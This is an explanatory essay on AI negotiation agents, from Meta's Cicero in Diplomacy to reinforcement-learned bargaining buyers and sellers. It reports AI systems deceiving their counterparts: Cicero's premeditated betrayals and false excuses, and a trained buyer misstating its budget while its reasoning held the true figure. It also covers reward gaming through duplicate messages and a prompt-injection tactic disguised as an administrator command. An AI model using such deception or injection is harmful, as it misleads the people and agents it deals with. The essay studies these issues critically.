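A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes Cicero's messages. It was trained to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. Imitation alone would have produced plausible messages unrelated to Cicero's plans, so the designers labelled every training message with an intent, meaning the orders that the sender and the recipient would probably give if the conversation stopped there. A separate model predicted these orders. It was trained only on cases in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, so that the labels would match the content of the messages.

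During a game, the planner supplies an intent for both Cicero and the recipient of a message. Cicero's intent is the set of orders it currently plans to give. The recipient's is the set of orders that would help Cicero most, chosen from those the recipient is reasonably likely to give. A plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's support might yield the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero recalculates the intents whenever it sends or receives a message. In a test on 126 positions, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but had no intents.

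Cicero drafts several messages and filters them. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in a small test they caught 83% of it. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how the other players would respond to each message and removes those that would make Cicero's planned orders less valuable, such as a message telling a neighbour about an upcoming invasion.

Because of this division, the language model did not have to learn which moves are legal or wise. Reinforcement learning was not applied to the English messages, so the system could not earn reward by inventing a strange private language. The codes in the 2018 haggling system had served a similar purpose to Cicero's intents, but an intent can describe a whole set of coordinated orders for two players. The drawback is that Cicero plans its messages only in terms of moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge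 that it did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, and that the intents gave it little control over asking questions or explaining itself.

### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. With seven players in each game, the overall average is always 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

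The players did not know that one of them was a program until the research was over. The website had a general notice about AI research, but Meta did not disclose Cicero's presence in these games because, in earlier experiments without conversation, some people had tried to identify the bot to attack it. One player expressed suspicion in a chat after a game. Negotiation lasted five minutes a turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes pass as human ones. The result is strong evidence about fast games against people who assume their opponents are human.

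### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner had kept Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, who worked on Cicero and had led the 2017 project, said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed both statements after going through the game transcripts.

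In the main example from Park and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the promise to England after planning the invasion with Germany. In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, then explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. When a player asked where it had been after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

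Cicero's design helps to explain how this could happen. At best, the intents made a message match the orders Cicero planned for the current turn when it wrote the message. The plan could change a minute later, and Cicero did not have to tell anyone. For later turns, the intents came from a model imitating human players, so a promise about what France would do if someone invaded was only loosely tied to any plan. The excuse about a girlfriend had nothing to do with orders. Its wording came from a model trained on messages by people, who make such excuses, and not from any reward for inventing her. The 2017 agents, by contrast, feigned interest in pursuit of points.

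*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes one from Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team. He reports that when Cicero was about to do something a player would dislike, every honest draft message was strategically harmful, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time, and players frequently accepted this and kept cooperating. Zijlstra says Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing. That may well be true of its orders, but the apology was false and gained it an advantage.

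Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some goal other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions of its own. By that definition, staying silent when convenient and later making an excuse is deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) interprets Cicero's deception as a by-product of pursuing goals in a game that penalises players for revealing hostile plans.

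Checking an agent's messages would not remove its incentive to mislead, because moves can mislead too. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy without conversation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes its method, which combines self-play and planning while keeping the agent's play close to human behaviour. Playing as Italy, Diplodocus repeatedly supported Zijlstra's Austrian units in ways that had no tactical use, and he took this as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

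The transcripts that Park and colleagues quote refute the claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", in any ordinary sense of the words. The claim that it was "largely honest" is about how often it was honest, which the quoted transcripts can't establish.

### How much did the talking matter?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often players lied and how often conversations changed their plans. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero and knew that a bot was present. People marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. They also entered their planned moves before talking, while Cicero's plans came from its logged intents. A program then compared plans, messages and final orders.

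| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, which partly supports Meta's claim. But about half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were false alarms, and it could only compare specific moves, so it missed betrayals of a general alliance and deceptions that developed over a long conversation. People still suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They were poor judges, and correctly spotted only five lies by other people.

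Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so chance alone would have given them about 14 wins. Comparing results by country is more informative. Cicero averaged 7.9 supply centres at the end of the game as Austria and 6.9 as Turkey, while people averaged 1.0 and 1.1. The two were nearly level as Italy. But people were about twice as good at persuading one another as Cicero was at persuading them, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won mainly through strategy.

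They tested this more directly in 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The three did best when they could discuss moves, but they gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than when they sent random old messages, and the difference was not statistically significant. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, as the table shows. The study did not remove Cicero's language in games against people, who may be less willing to cooperate with a player that sends nonsense. So there is good evidence that strategy was Cicero's main strength, but weaker evidence about how well it could have done without talking.

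### Language models at the same board

Fine-tuned language models can now also do the planning. *DipLLM* (2025) tested one in games without conversation, each time against six copies of another agent from a pool that included Cicero. The model averaged 23.0% of the score. None of the agents used the extra search that strengthened Cicero's play in 2022.

General-purpose models can also play the full game from a written prompt, without Diplomacy training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Their score combines years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the smallest model scored 29.4. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders as invalid. A prompt that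 urged attack raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games out of ten to nine.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises by four models, which broke between 35% and 51% of them in their next orders. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, which count broken commitments per message, including messages that promise nothing. Not every broken promise is a betrayal, since the models most often broke promises of support or joint attack, and support orders are also the ones they tend to get wrong. A second AI model judged whether each promise had been kept, with only moderate reliability.

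In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over powers that all regarded it as an enemy. One permitted tactic was prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text from an outside party as an instruction. Here, the text was a message disguised as a command from an administrator. This worked 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lying. Mistral-Small played all the targets, so the rates may differ for other models.

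Models can also be trained to imitate human negotiators more closely. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write replies in 1,000 situations from human games, then compared the models' use of eight tactics, such as reasoning, apology and compliments, with that of the human players. The models' use of tactics became more like the humans' after training on 18,420 messages from turns in which the human sender gained ground. The trained models did not play the game, so it is unknown whether they would win more.

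Researchers are again using reinforcement learning to train the wording of messages. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, on messages and moves together, with no penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The model gained 1 point for each supply centre it won and lost 1 point for each it gave up, with smaller terms that included 0.02 points for every message sent during a movement phase. One of two training runs improved. The other levelled off because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase.

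In the successful run, the model asked more questions to gather intelligence, divided the map into spheres of influence, and increasingly imitated Napoleon, using royal titles. It also began to send duplicate messages, because 50 of them earned as much as capturing a supply centre. More surprisingly, it began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing.

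## A buyer trained to maximise its savings, 2026

Cicero's designers did not use reinforcement learning to train its English. In the same year, Etan Green and Barry Plunkett trained a bargaining agent that used no language, described in *The Science of the Deal* (2022). The agent haggled under the rules of eBay's "Best Offer" listings, where the seller posts a price and the two sides can then make up to three offers each.

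In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) trained a neural network on a large record of past negotiations to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers respond. The agent then bargained with millions of people simulated by the network in a couple of days. They explain that they could not make millions of real offers on eBay or rely on self-play, which has the same weakness in bargaining as in Diplomacy.

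As a buyer, the agent learned to open with lower offers than people do and to bargain for longer. As a seller, it learned to turn down most first offers, especially generous ones. Someone who offers $95 for a $100 item can probably pay $100, and people often respond to a refusal by paying the full price. Most of the gain came from simple rules like this one, which human traders could use too.

How well these rules work on eBay depends on how closely the simulator matches real people, and it had two known gaps. The data recorded whether a message came with an offer, but not what the message said. If polite messages tend to win acceptances and rude ones refusals, a simulator built without the wording will produce both responses, apparently at random. The simulator also had no data on how people respond to offers that nobody makes, such as $0, so Green and Plunkett limited the agent to offers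 that were common in the data.

Because a language model can respond to any offer and any message, researchers can use one as the seller and train a buyer's words and prices together. Liu and colleagues did this in April 2026.

### The game and the reward

The buyer is a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It haggles over products from a dataset of 930 Amazon listings, 802 used for training and 128 for testing. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost, which are their reservation prices. Each negotiation lasts at most six rounds, and the buyer speaks first.

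In each turn, the model first writes private reasoning, which the program removes before passing the turn on. It then writes a short message to the other side, followed by a formal action: propose a price, reject, accept the other side's last offer, or quit. Only the formal action counts towards a deal.

The seller is the same Qwen3 model, but training never changes it. Its instructions are to get a high price and keep its cost secret. A program intercepts any reply that breaks the format or would sell below cost. Without this check, the buyer could have earned reward by finding phrases that confuse the seller into selling at a loss, instead of by learning to bargain.

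If the two sides agree on a price *P*, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. The program limits the result to between −1 and 1. If there is no deal, the reward is 0. If the buyer breaks the format or proposes a price above its budget, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1.

One test product is a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the bargaining range is $32.76. A deal at $30 saves the buyer $26 and earns 26 / 32.76 = 0.79. Paying $56 earns 0, the same as no deal, and buying at cost earns 1.

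Now suppose the budget is only $20, so that no price suits both sides. The gap between budget and cost is $3.24. A deal at the seller's cost gives −3.24 / 3.24 = −1, and a deal at $25 gives −1.54, which the program raises to −1. Liu and colleagues describe a graded penalty between −1 and 0 in such cases. But a seller that never sells below cost can't offer a price that loses the buyer less than the whole gap, so every deal earns exactly −1. The buyer still learns to walk away, since quitting earns 0. (Some other rewards for training negotiators give no credit for walking away from a bad deal.)

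Liu and colleagues trained the buyer with GRPO. In each of 60 iterations, the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products, or 512 negotiations per iteration and about 30,700 in total. They set the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model to zero, so only the reward influenced how the buyer's language changed.

### Four phases of training

The untrained model tended to open close to its budget, which left it little room to bargain. During the first 12 iterations it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. It also almost stopped proposing prices above its budget, because each violation carried a one-point penalty.

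Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer bargained too hard. Its opening offers reached a low point and sellers refused them. Conversations dragged on, and the deal rate fell to its lowest level of the run. The reward levelled off without collapsing, and some invented figures for the cologne show how that can happen. A stubborn buyer that gets a $26 price half the time earns an average reward of 0.46, while a more flexible one that settles at $40 nine times out of ten earns 0.44. Because these averages are so close, the reward barely favours either style.

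Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. The opening offers then fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to "advanced persuasion", meaning the buyer had learned to talk sellers down over several rounds.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The buyer may instead have learned which sequence of price offers this particular seller tends to accept, and its wording may matter little. One way to find out would be to have the trained buyer make the same offers with its messages removed or replaced, but the study reports no such test. Researchers did something similar with Cicero when they gave copies of it random old messages to send. The phases also come from a single training run, so another run might go through them differently.

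### How well the buyer bargained

In the main test, each buyer negotiated four times over each of the 128 unseen products. The strongest untrained model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, which received the same written instructions. Further tests replaced the seller with GPT-5.4 or made the usual seller hostile or pleading. The table shows average rewards, with deal rates in brackets.

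| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual seller | 0.766 (92%) | 0.013 (73%) | 0.402 (92%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | −0.017 (59%) | 0.380 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | −0.158 (35%) | 0.227 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | −0.369 (1%) | 0.026 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 (75%) | −0.274 (61%) | 0.182 (91%) |

Against the usual seller, GPT-5.4 closed as many deals as the trained buyer but got worse prices. It kept 44% of the surplus in the deals it made, compared with 84% for the trained buyer. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, kept 37%. Size and general reasoning ability apparently did not make up for a lack of practice at bargaining. However, the trained buyer had spent its whole training bargaining with the seller used in the test, while the other two were general-purpose models.

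The hostile sellers were also the same Qwen3 model, with a paragraph added to its instructions. One was told to plead sadly for a better price, another to threaten and insult, and a third to refuse almost everything. These tests show that the buyer does not become generous when the seller begs or give up when the seller is rude. They are weaker evidence of how well the buyer would do against an opponent that bargains differently.

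The study also reports inconsistent figures for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers. Its rewards are 0.126 and −0.001 in the main text, but 0.227 and 0.026 in the appendix, which the table follows. The trained buyer leads in both, but by less in the appendix, where its share of the surplus against the insulting seller is about twice GPT-5.4's, compared with more than three times in the main text.

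When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half and a quarter of its negotiations failed. Some of its success against the usual seller therefore came from exploiting that seller's weaknesses. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much reward as any other buyer in this test. Buying from GPT-5.4 was hard for every model. The untrained Qwen3 went over its budget in 32% of these negotiations, and GPT-5.4 earned a reward of only 0.182 as the buyer when it was also the seller.

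The study lists 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward and as its share of the surplus in completed deals. With a 75% deal rate, those two numbers can't be equal, which affects how to read the result. If the buyer kept 0.408 of the surplus in the deals it closed and earned nothing in the rest, its average reward would be about 0.31.

The appendix repeats the same value to four decimal places, but the share of the surplus in this table may count failed negotiations as zero. That would explain why, for most of the other buyers, the reward is almost exactly the listed share minus the rate of budget violations. In that case, the reward of 0.408 would be correct, and the trained buyer would have kept about 54% of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4.

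All of these opponents were language models. Facebook's 2017 agent also did well against the model it had trained with, but lost many of its deals with people. A buyer that opens at $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne may have the same problem with human sellers, because they can stop replying.

### "I can go no higher"

Liu and colleagues show two negotiations over the cologne. The untrained buyer opens at $50. The seller refuses and suggests $60. The buyer then offers $56, saying this is its maximum budget, and the seller accepts. The buyer has told the truth about its limit and earns a reward of 0.

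The trained buyer opens at $10 and says its budget is tight. The seller replies that it can't go below $30, which is false, since its cost is $23.24. The buyer offers $25. The seller notes in its private reasoning that $25 would be profitable, but refuses and asks for $35. The buyer reasons privately that $35 is "still under my budget of $56, so it's viable", but tells the seller it can't go above $30. The seller accepts $30, noting in its private reasoning that the buyer has capped its offer there.

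The buyer stated a limit $26 below its real one, immediately after writing down the real one, and the seller cited the false limit in its reasoning when it accepted $30. A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what caused its behaviour, so the seller might have accepted $30 anyway. But a negotiation like this earns a reward of 0.79, and if that is higher than the rewards for the buyer's other attempts, training reinforces the false statement along with the rest of what the buyer did.

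The formula has no term for honesty or for the seller's gain. Each dollar off the price of the cologne adds about 0.03 to the reward, whether the buyer got it by a false claim, a fair argument or patience. "I won't pay more than $30" would have been a truthful refusal, at least until the buyer changed its mind. If a false refusal works slightly better on the seller than a truthful one, training will favour it.

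Not all of the buyer's misleading language came from training. Every buyer's instructions include a sample turn in which someone pleads a tight budget and offers $10 for an apple. The trained buyer's opening message nearly copies that turn, including the price. The seller, which had no training in bargaining, misstated its own limit in the same conversation. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model's existing habit more frequent or more extreme.

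A later study by the same group, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), contains more cases like the cologne. It used copies of the trained buyer as customers for a seller that was itself learning. One copy had a budget of $18.13 and wrote that it could only afford $9.05. Another had $17.64 and wrote that it couldn't go higher than $9.95. The program had fixed their opening prices, but the copies generated the claims about what they could afford themselves.

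The seller in that study also earned reward for its surplus. Its cost was $18.75, but it told three buyers in turn that it could not accept less than $34.99, then sold to one of them for $32.50. Before training, the same model had claimed a minimum of $20 and accepted $19. Both versions misstated their limit, claiming a minimum $1.25 above cost before training and $16.24 above cost after.

### Ordinary bluffing or learned deception?

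People often make such claims when they bargain, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether they are lies. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, considers a homeowner who would take $80,000 but tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest acceptable price. By standard definitions this is a lie, because it is a deliberate falsehood meant to deceive. Carson argues that it typically isn't one, because negotiators don't vouch for such statements as people usually do for what they say. On this view, the cologne buyer was not lying either.

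Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, accepts that misstating a reservation price is a lie but defends it in some circumstances. He doubts that people consent to being lied to when they negotiate. In his example, a puritan named Paolo joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. Paolo has not consented to being bluffed, but he assumes the risk by playing, because he knows that poker involves bluffing and it would be unfair to make the others change their game for him. Strudler argues that a negotiator likewise assumes the risk of hearing a false reservation price if they take that risk knowingly and voluntarily, and if it is fair to expose them to it.

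Common attitudes and some professional rules are also fairly tolerant of lying in negotiations. *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) cites a survey of British consumers that compared six kinds of lie. They thought lying about one's finances while negotiating for a car was less wrong than every other kind except lying about one's age to buy a beer. The American model rules of conduct for lawyers make an exception for statements about prices and acceptable settlements.

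Sherwood nonetheless argues that lying in a negotiation is as wrong as lying anywhere else. If both sides had agreed that lying was acceptable, he reasons, they could say so openly without changing anything. But if a negotiator announced "I may lie about my limit", claims about limits would no longer persuade anyone, because a false claim works only if the other side might believe it. Strudler replies that people can agree to hear some lies without knowing which statements are false, as players do in a parlour game called Liar, Liar. But he concedes that there is no reason to think people in business negotiations actually give this consent.

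Sherwood defines a lie as asserting something one believes to be false, with the intent to deceive and disadvantage another. Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is disputed, but the buyer misstated its budget while its private reasoning contained the true figure. That comes closer to meeting Sherwood's definition than anything in the transcripts of Facebook's agents, which recorded no private reasoning. Park and colleagues applied a definition to Cicero that does not require the system to have beliefs, but does require the deception to be systematic. Liu and colleagues did not count how often the buyer misstated its budget, and a handful of transcripts can't establish that it did so systematically.

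*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty before and after this kind of training. It used a smaller Qwen3 model, with eight billion parameters, and rewarded it for its own share of the surplus. A second AI model, GPT-5.2, knew both sides' limits and rated each negotiator's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. After the model was trained as a buyer, it got prices lower by 45% of the bargaining range, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35 points. When it was trained as a seller, its rating fell by up to 0.72 points, and in one version the untrained buyer paid more than its own limit on average.

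That reward had no term for deception, and the training included a mechanism to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The result supports the view that a reward for profit alone can make a model less honest. But dishonesty was also common in models without this training. Five general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mostly scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs. A score of 1 means the statements were misleading but technically true.

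It is also unclear how much the dishonesty helped. In these experiments, the untrained models that knew both limits were misleading but still got less than half of the surplus. One trained version demanded more extreme prices, while its messages stayed as bland as before. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore attribute the harm mainly to the offers. If the same is true of the cologne buyer, its false limit may have contributed less to the $30 price than its slowness to raise its offers.

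By the ordinary standards of haggling, the buyer's claim was a bluff, and the seller was bluffing too. The buyer's bluffing was probably also learned, at least in part, because the untrained buyer had revealed its budget and earned nothing. The stronger reason for concern is that people tolerate bluffing only within limits, and the reward sets no such limits. Sherwood describes a salesman who falsely claims that his boss forbids discounts and that other customers are interested in the machine he is selling. The lawyers' exception would cover the claim about discounts, but the claim about other customers could count as fraud, although courts have rarely treated it that way.

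Both kinds of claim earn the same surplus reward if they move the price by the same amount. The buyer has few opportunities to go further in this game, because both sides see the same product description and negotiate only over price. A buyer trained the same way to negotiate for used cars or supply contracts could learn to invent rival offers or misstate delivery dates.

Strudler's fairness condition is also harder to meet when the bluffer is a machine. When two language models negotiate in a simulation, nothing that matters to anyone is at risk. A person selling a bicycle online may expect some bluffing from other people, but not necessarily from a program that has practised on tens of thousands of negotiations and feels no embarrassment when caught. Whether the seller has knowingly taken that risk depends partly on whether anyone told them they were dealing with an agent.

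Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend changing the reward, adding outside constraints on honesty or training directly against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators. The training program has access to the buyer's budget, so it could deduct points whenever the buyer states a maximum below that budget. It would have to detect such claims in ordinary English, though, and the buyer might learn to write "that's my best offer" instead, which suggests a limit without stating one.

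## Sellers and traders trained under other rewards, 2026

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer to maximise its savings, scoring it 0 for walking away and −1 for a deal at a loss, so it could learn which deals to refuse. Two other studies from 2026 scored these outcomes differently. Bergemann and colleagues gave their negotiators the same score for walking away as for taking a loss. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) penalised every failure to agree. The two studies also differ in their models, games and opponents, so the reward can't explain every difference between their results.

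### A tournament of models without bargaining training

Bergemann and colleagues first compared general-purpose models that had only written instructions. Their simulated marketplace lists 2,332 products from CraigslistBargain and Amazon. The seller posts a price, and the two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. In each turn an agent may use up to three commands, for instance to look up past prices, send a message and make an offer. Only formal offers and the replies to them count towards a deal.

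DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargained as buyer and as seller with all five models, including themselves, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. All five date from 2025, so their ranking is of little use for judging current models, and how the better ones won is more informative.

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in completed deals, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. It also had the highest deal rates, 98% as a buyer and 96% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, yet it had the lowest deal rate, 86%, and the smallest share of the surplus, 24%. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 and has offered $40. At its average rate of concession, Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise the offer to about $80 in the next round, while o3 would raise it to about $68.

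As a seller, o3 opened at an average of three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller uses successive offers to find out how much each buyer will pay. o3 kept 88% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% when selling to a copy of itself.

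A high opening price can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both opened at just over twice their cost, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 73% of the surplus as a seller and GPT-4.1 only 58%. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly, and it also lost more sales than any other seller. Five models are too few to separate the effects of these habits. The instructions also advised every model to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each one followed advice.

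In 200 of the 600 sales there was no bargaining range, and the models rarely made a deal. But with o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Neither sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers, so a test with only those buyers would have suggested that both models reliably keep to their limits.

### The limit on what bargaining can achieve

When o3 bargained with itself, it closed 99% of the sales in which some price was acceptable to both sides, and at most one of the 200 in which no such price existed. This is close to perfect, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no trading procedure can guarantee a perfect result.

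The bicycle sale, with a seller who needs $60 and a buyer who will pay $100, gives an idea of why. A procedure could ask both people for their limits and make the trade whenever the buyer's is higher. If the price depends on the buyer's answer, the buyer has a reason to name less than $100. Charging the buyer the seller's limit, $60, would remove that reason, and paying the seller the buyer's limit, $100, would do the same for the seller. Both people would then have reason to be honest and every worthwhile deal would go through, but someone would have to supply the missing $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can achieve this without a shortfall, as long as both sides are free to refuse and neither can be sure beforehand that a deal is possible.

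In an ordinary sale nobody supplies the $40. People protect themselves by asking for more than they need, and some good deals fail. A seller who needs $60, for example, could refuse $75 in the hope of $90, and would sometimes lose the sale. Copies of o3 came so close to closing every deal presumably because they didn't fully exploit what they alone knew. The theorem shows only that some loss is unavoidable, and in a particular market the loss may be small.

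### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had held with itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller, and learned from the outcomes through GRPO, with eight attempts at each sale.

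The table covers sales that had a range, with GPT-4.1 as the other party. Each cell gives the figures before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column multiplies the surplus share by the deal rate, so it counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model and role | Surplus share in completed deals (%) | Deal rate (%) | Share × deal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22 → 41 → 20 | 70 → 86 → 70 | 16 → 35 → 14 |
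| 8B seller | 33 → 61 → 32 | 80 → 70 → 78 | 26 → 43 → 25 |
| 14B buyer | 23 → 45 → 22 | 97 → 72 → 96 | 23 → 32 → 21 |
| 14B seller | 39 → 58 → 40 | 97 → 49 → 99 | 38 → 29 → 40 |

Imitation raised the surplus share in all four rows and lowered the deal rate in three of them. The exception was the smaller model as a buyer, which had been so weak that imitation may mainly have taught it to bargain coherently. After imitation, the larger model closed fewer than half of its sales. Reinforcement learning then undid both the rise in surplus share and the fall in deal rate. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which the models had not negotiated with in training.

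Imitation helped most when the buyer's budget was low, which made the range narrow. In the fifth of sales with the lowest budgets, the smaller model kept 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini. It kept 31.5% after imitation and 6.9% after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{surplus}}$$

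Each term lies between 0 and 1. The format term is the share of messages that contain a readable command, and the execution term is the share of those commands that run. The consistency term drops if the model contradicts itself, for example by accepting an offer worse than one it has already refused. The surplus term is the model's share of the surplus, or 0 if there is no deal.

A deal at a loss also gets 0 for surplus. Suppose a seller needs $60 and the buyer will pay at most $50. If everything else is in order, the seller earns 1.5 points whether it walks away or sells for $50 and loses $10, so the reward can't teach it to walk away. When there is a price both sides would accept, almost any deal earns more than walking away. Training therefore encouraged the models to close deals and did not discourage them from closing at a loss.

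The smaller model's record as a seller fits this account. In sales without a range, it sold to o3-mini at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger model almost never sold at a loss at any stage.

Bergemann and colleagues explain the fall in surplus share in the same way, but the last column of the table does not fit this explanation well. That column is roughly the average of the surplus term on these sales, and it fell during reinforcement learning in three of the four rows. Training on the surplus term alone should have preserved the stricter style the models had learned from imitation, except in the larger seller, which was losing too many deals. Something else probably contributed. The other three terms are worth up to 1.5 points together, and a quick, simple deal leaves fewer chances to lose those points. It is also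 surprising that two opposite kinds of training returned both models almost exactly to where they started.

The study proposes an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss, more varied opponents, and training models to stay within their limits before rewarding them for surplus.

Each round of negotiation adds about 1,100 tokens. When a transcript outgrew the available space, the program ended it with an artificial decision to quit and a reward of 0. An early version used the double quotation mark as the placeholder for this decision, so the low reward made the model less likely to write quotation marks late in a negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues switched to a padding token that the model never writes.

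### Contracts with many terms

In Bergemann and colleagues' marketplace, the two sides negotiate little besides price, while Tabacof and Joglekar used contracts with 7 to 10 terms. In a car sale, these include the price, model, interior, service plan and accessories. The two sides want opposite things on three to five terms, such as price. On the others, each side has its own preferred option and priorities, so they can trade concessions on terms they care less about for gains on terms they care more about (logrolling). Neither side sees the other's preferences, and they negotiate for at most 12 rounds.

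Only the seller learned. Its reward, in slightly simplified notation, was:

$$r = \begin{cases} U & \text{if there is a deal} \\ -0.3 & \text{if there is none} \end{cases} \;-\; 0.05\,m \;-\; 0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\,n-9)}{3}$$

*U* measures how good the contract is for the seller, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. *m* is the share of the seller's turns that the program can't read, and *n* is the number of rounds. Even the worst contract earns more than no deal.

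Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, as sellers. The buyers in training were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. They then tested each seller in the same 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A deal scored *U* and a failure scored −0.3.

| Gemma 4 size | Untrained | Trained at the standard learning rate | Trained at three times that rate |
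|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard learning rate, the gain from training grows with model size, from +0.001 for the smallest model, which is indistinguishable from zero, to +0.078 for the largest. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters, and according to the training logs, the smallest model's had hardly moved, so its result doesn't show that small models can't learn to negotiate. Tripling the rate raised the 4.5B model's gain from +0.023 to +0.089, with 56 updates instead of 104. The two larger models did about as well in the longer run at the standard rate as in the shorter run at the tripled rate.

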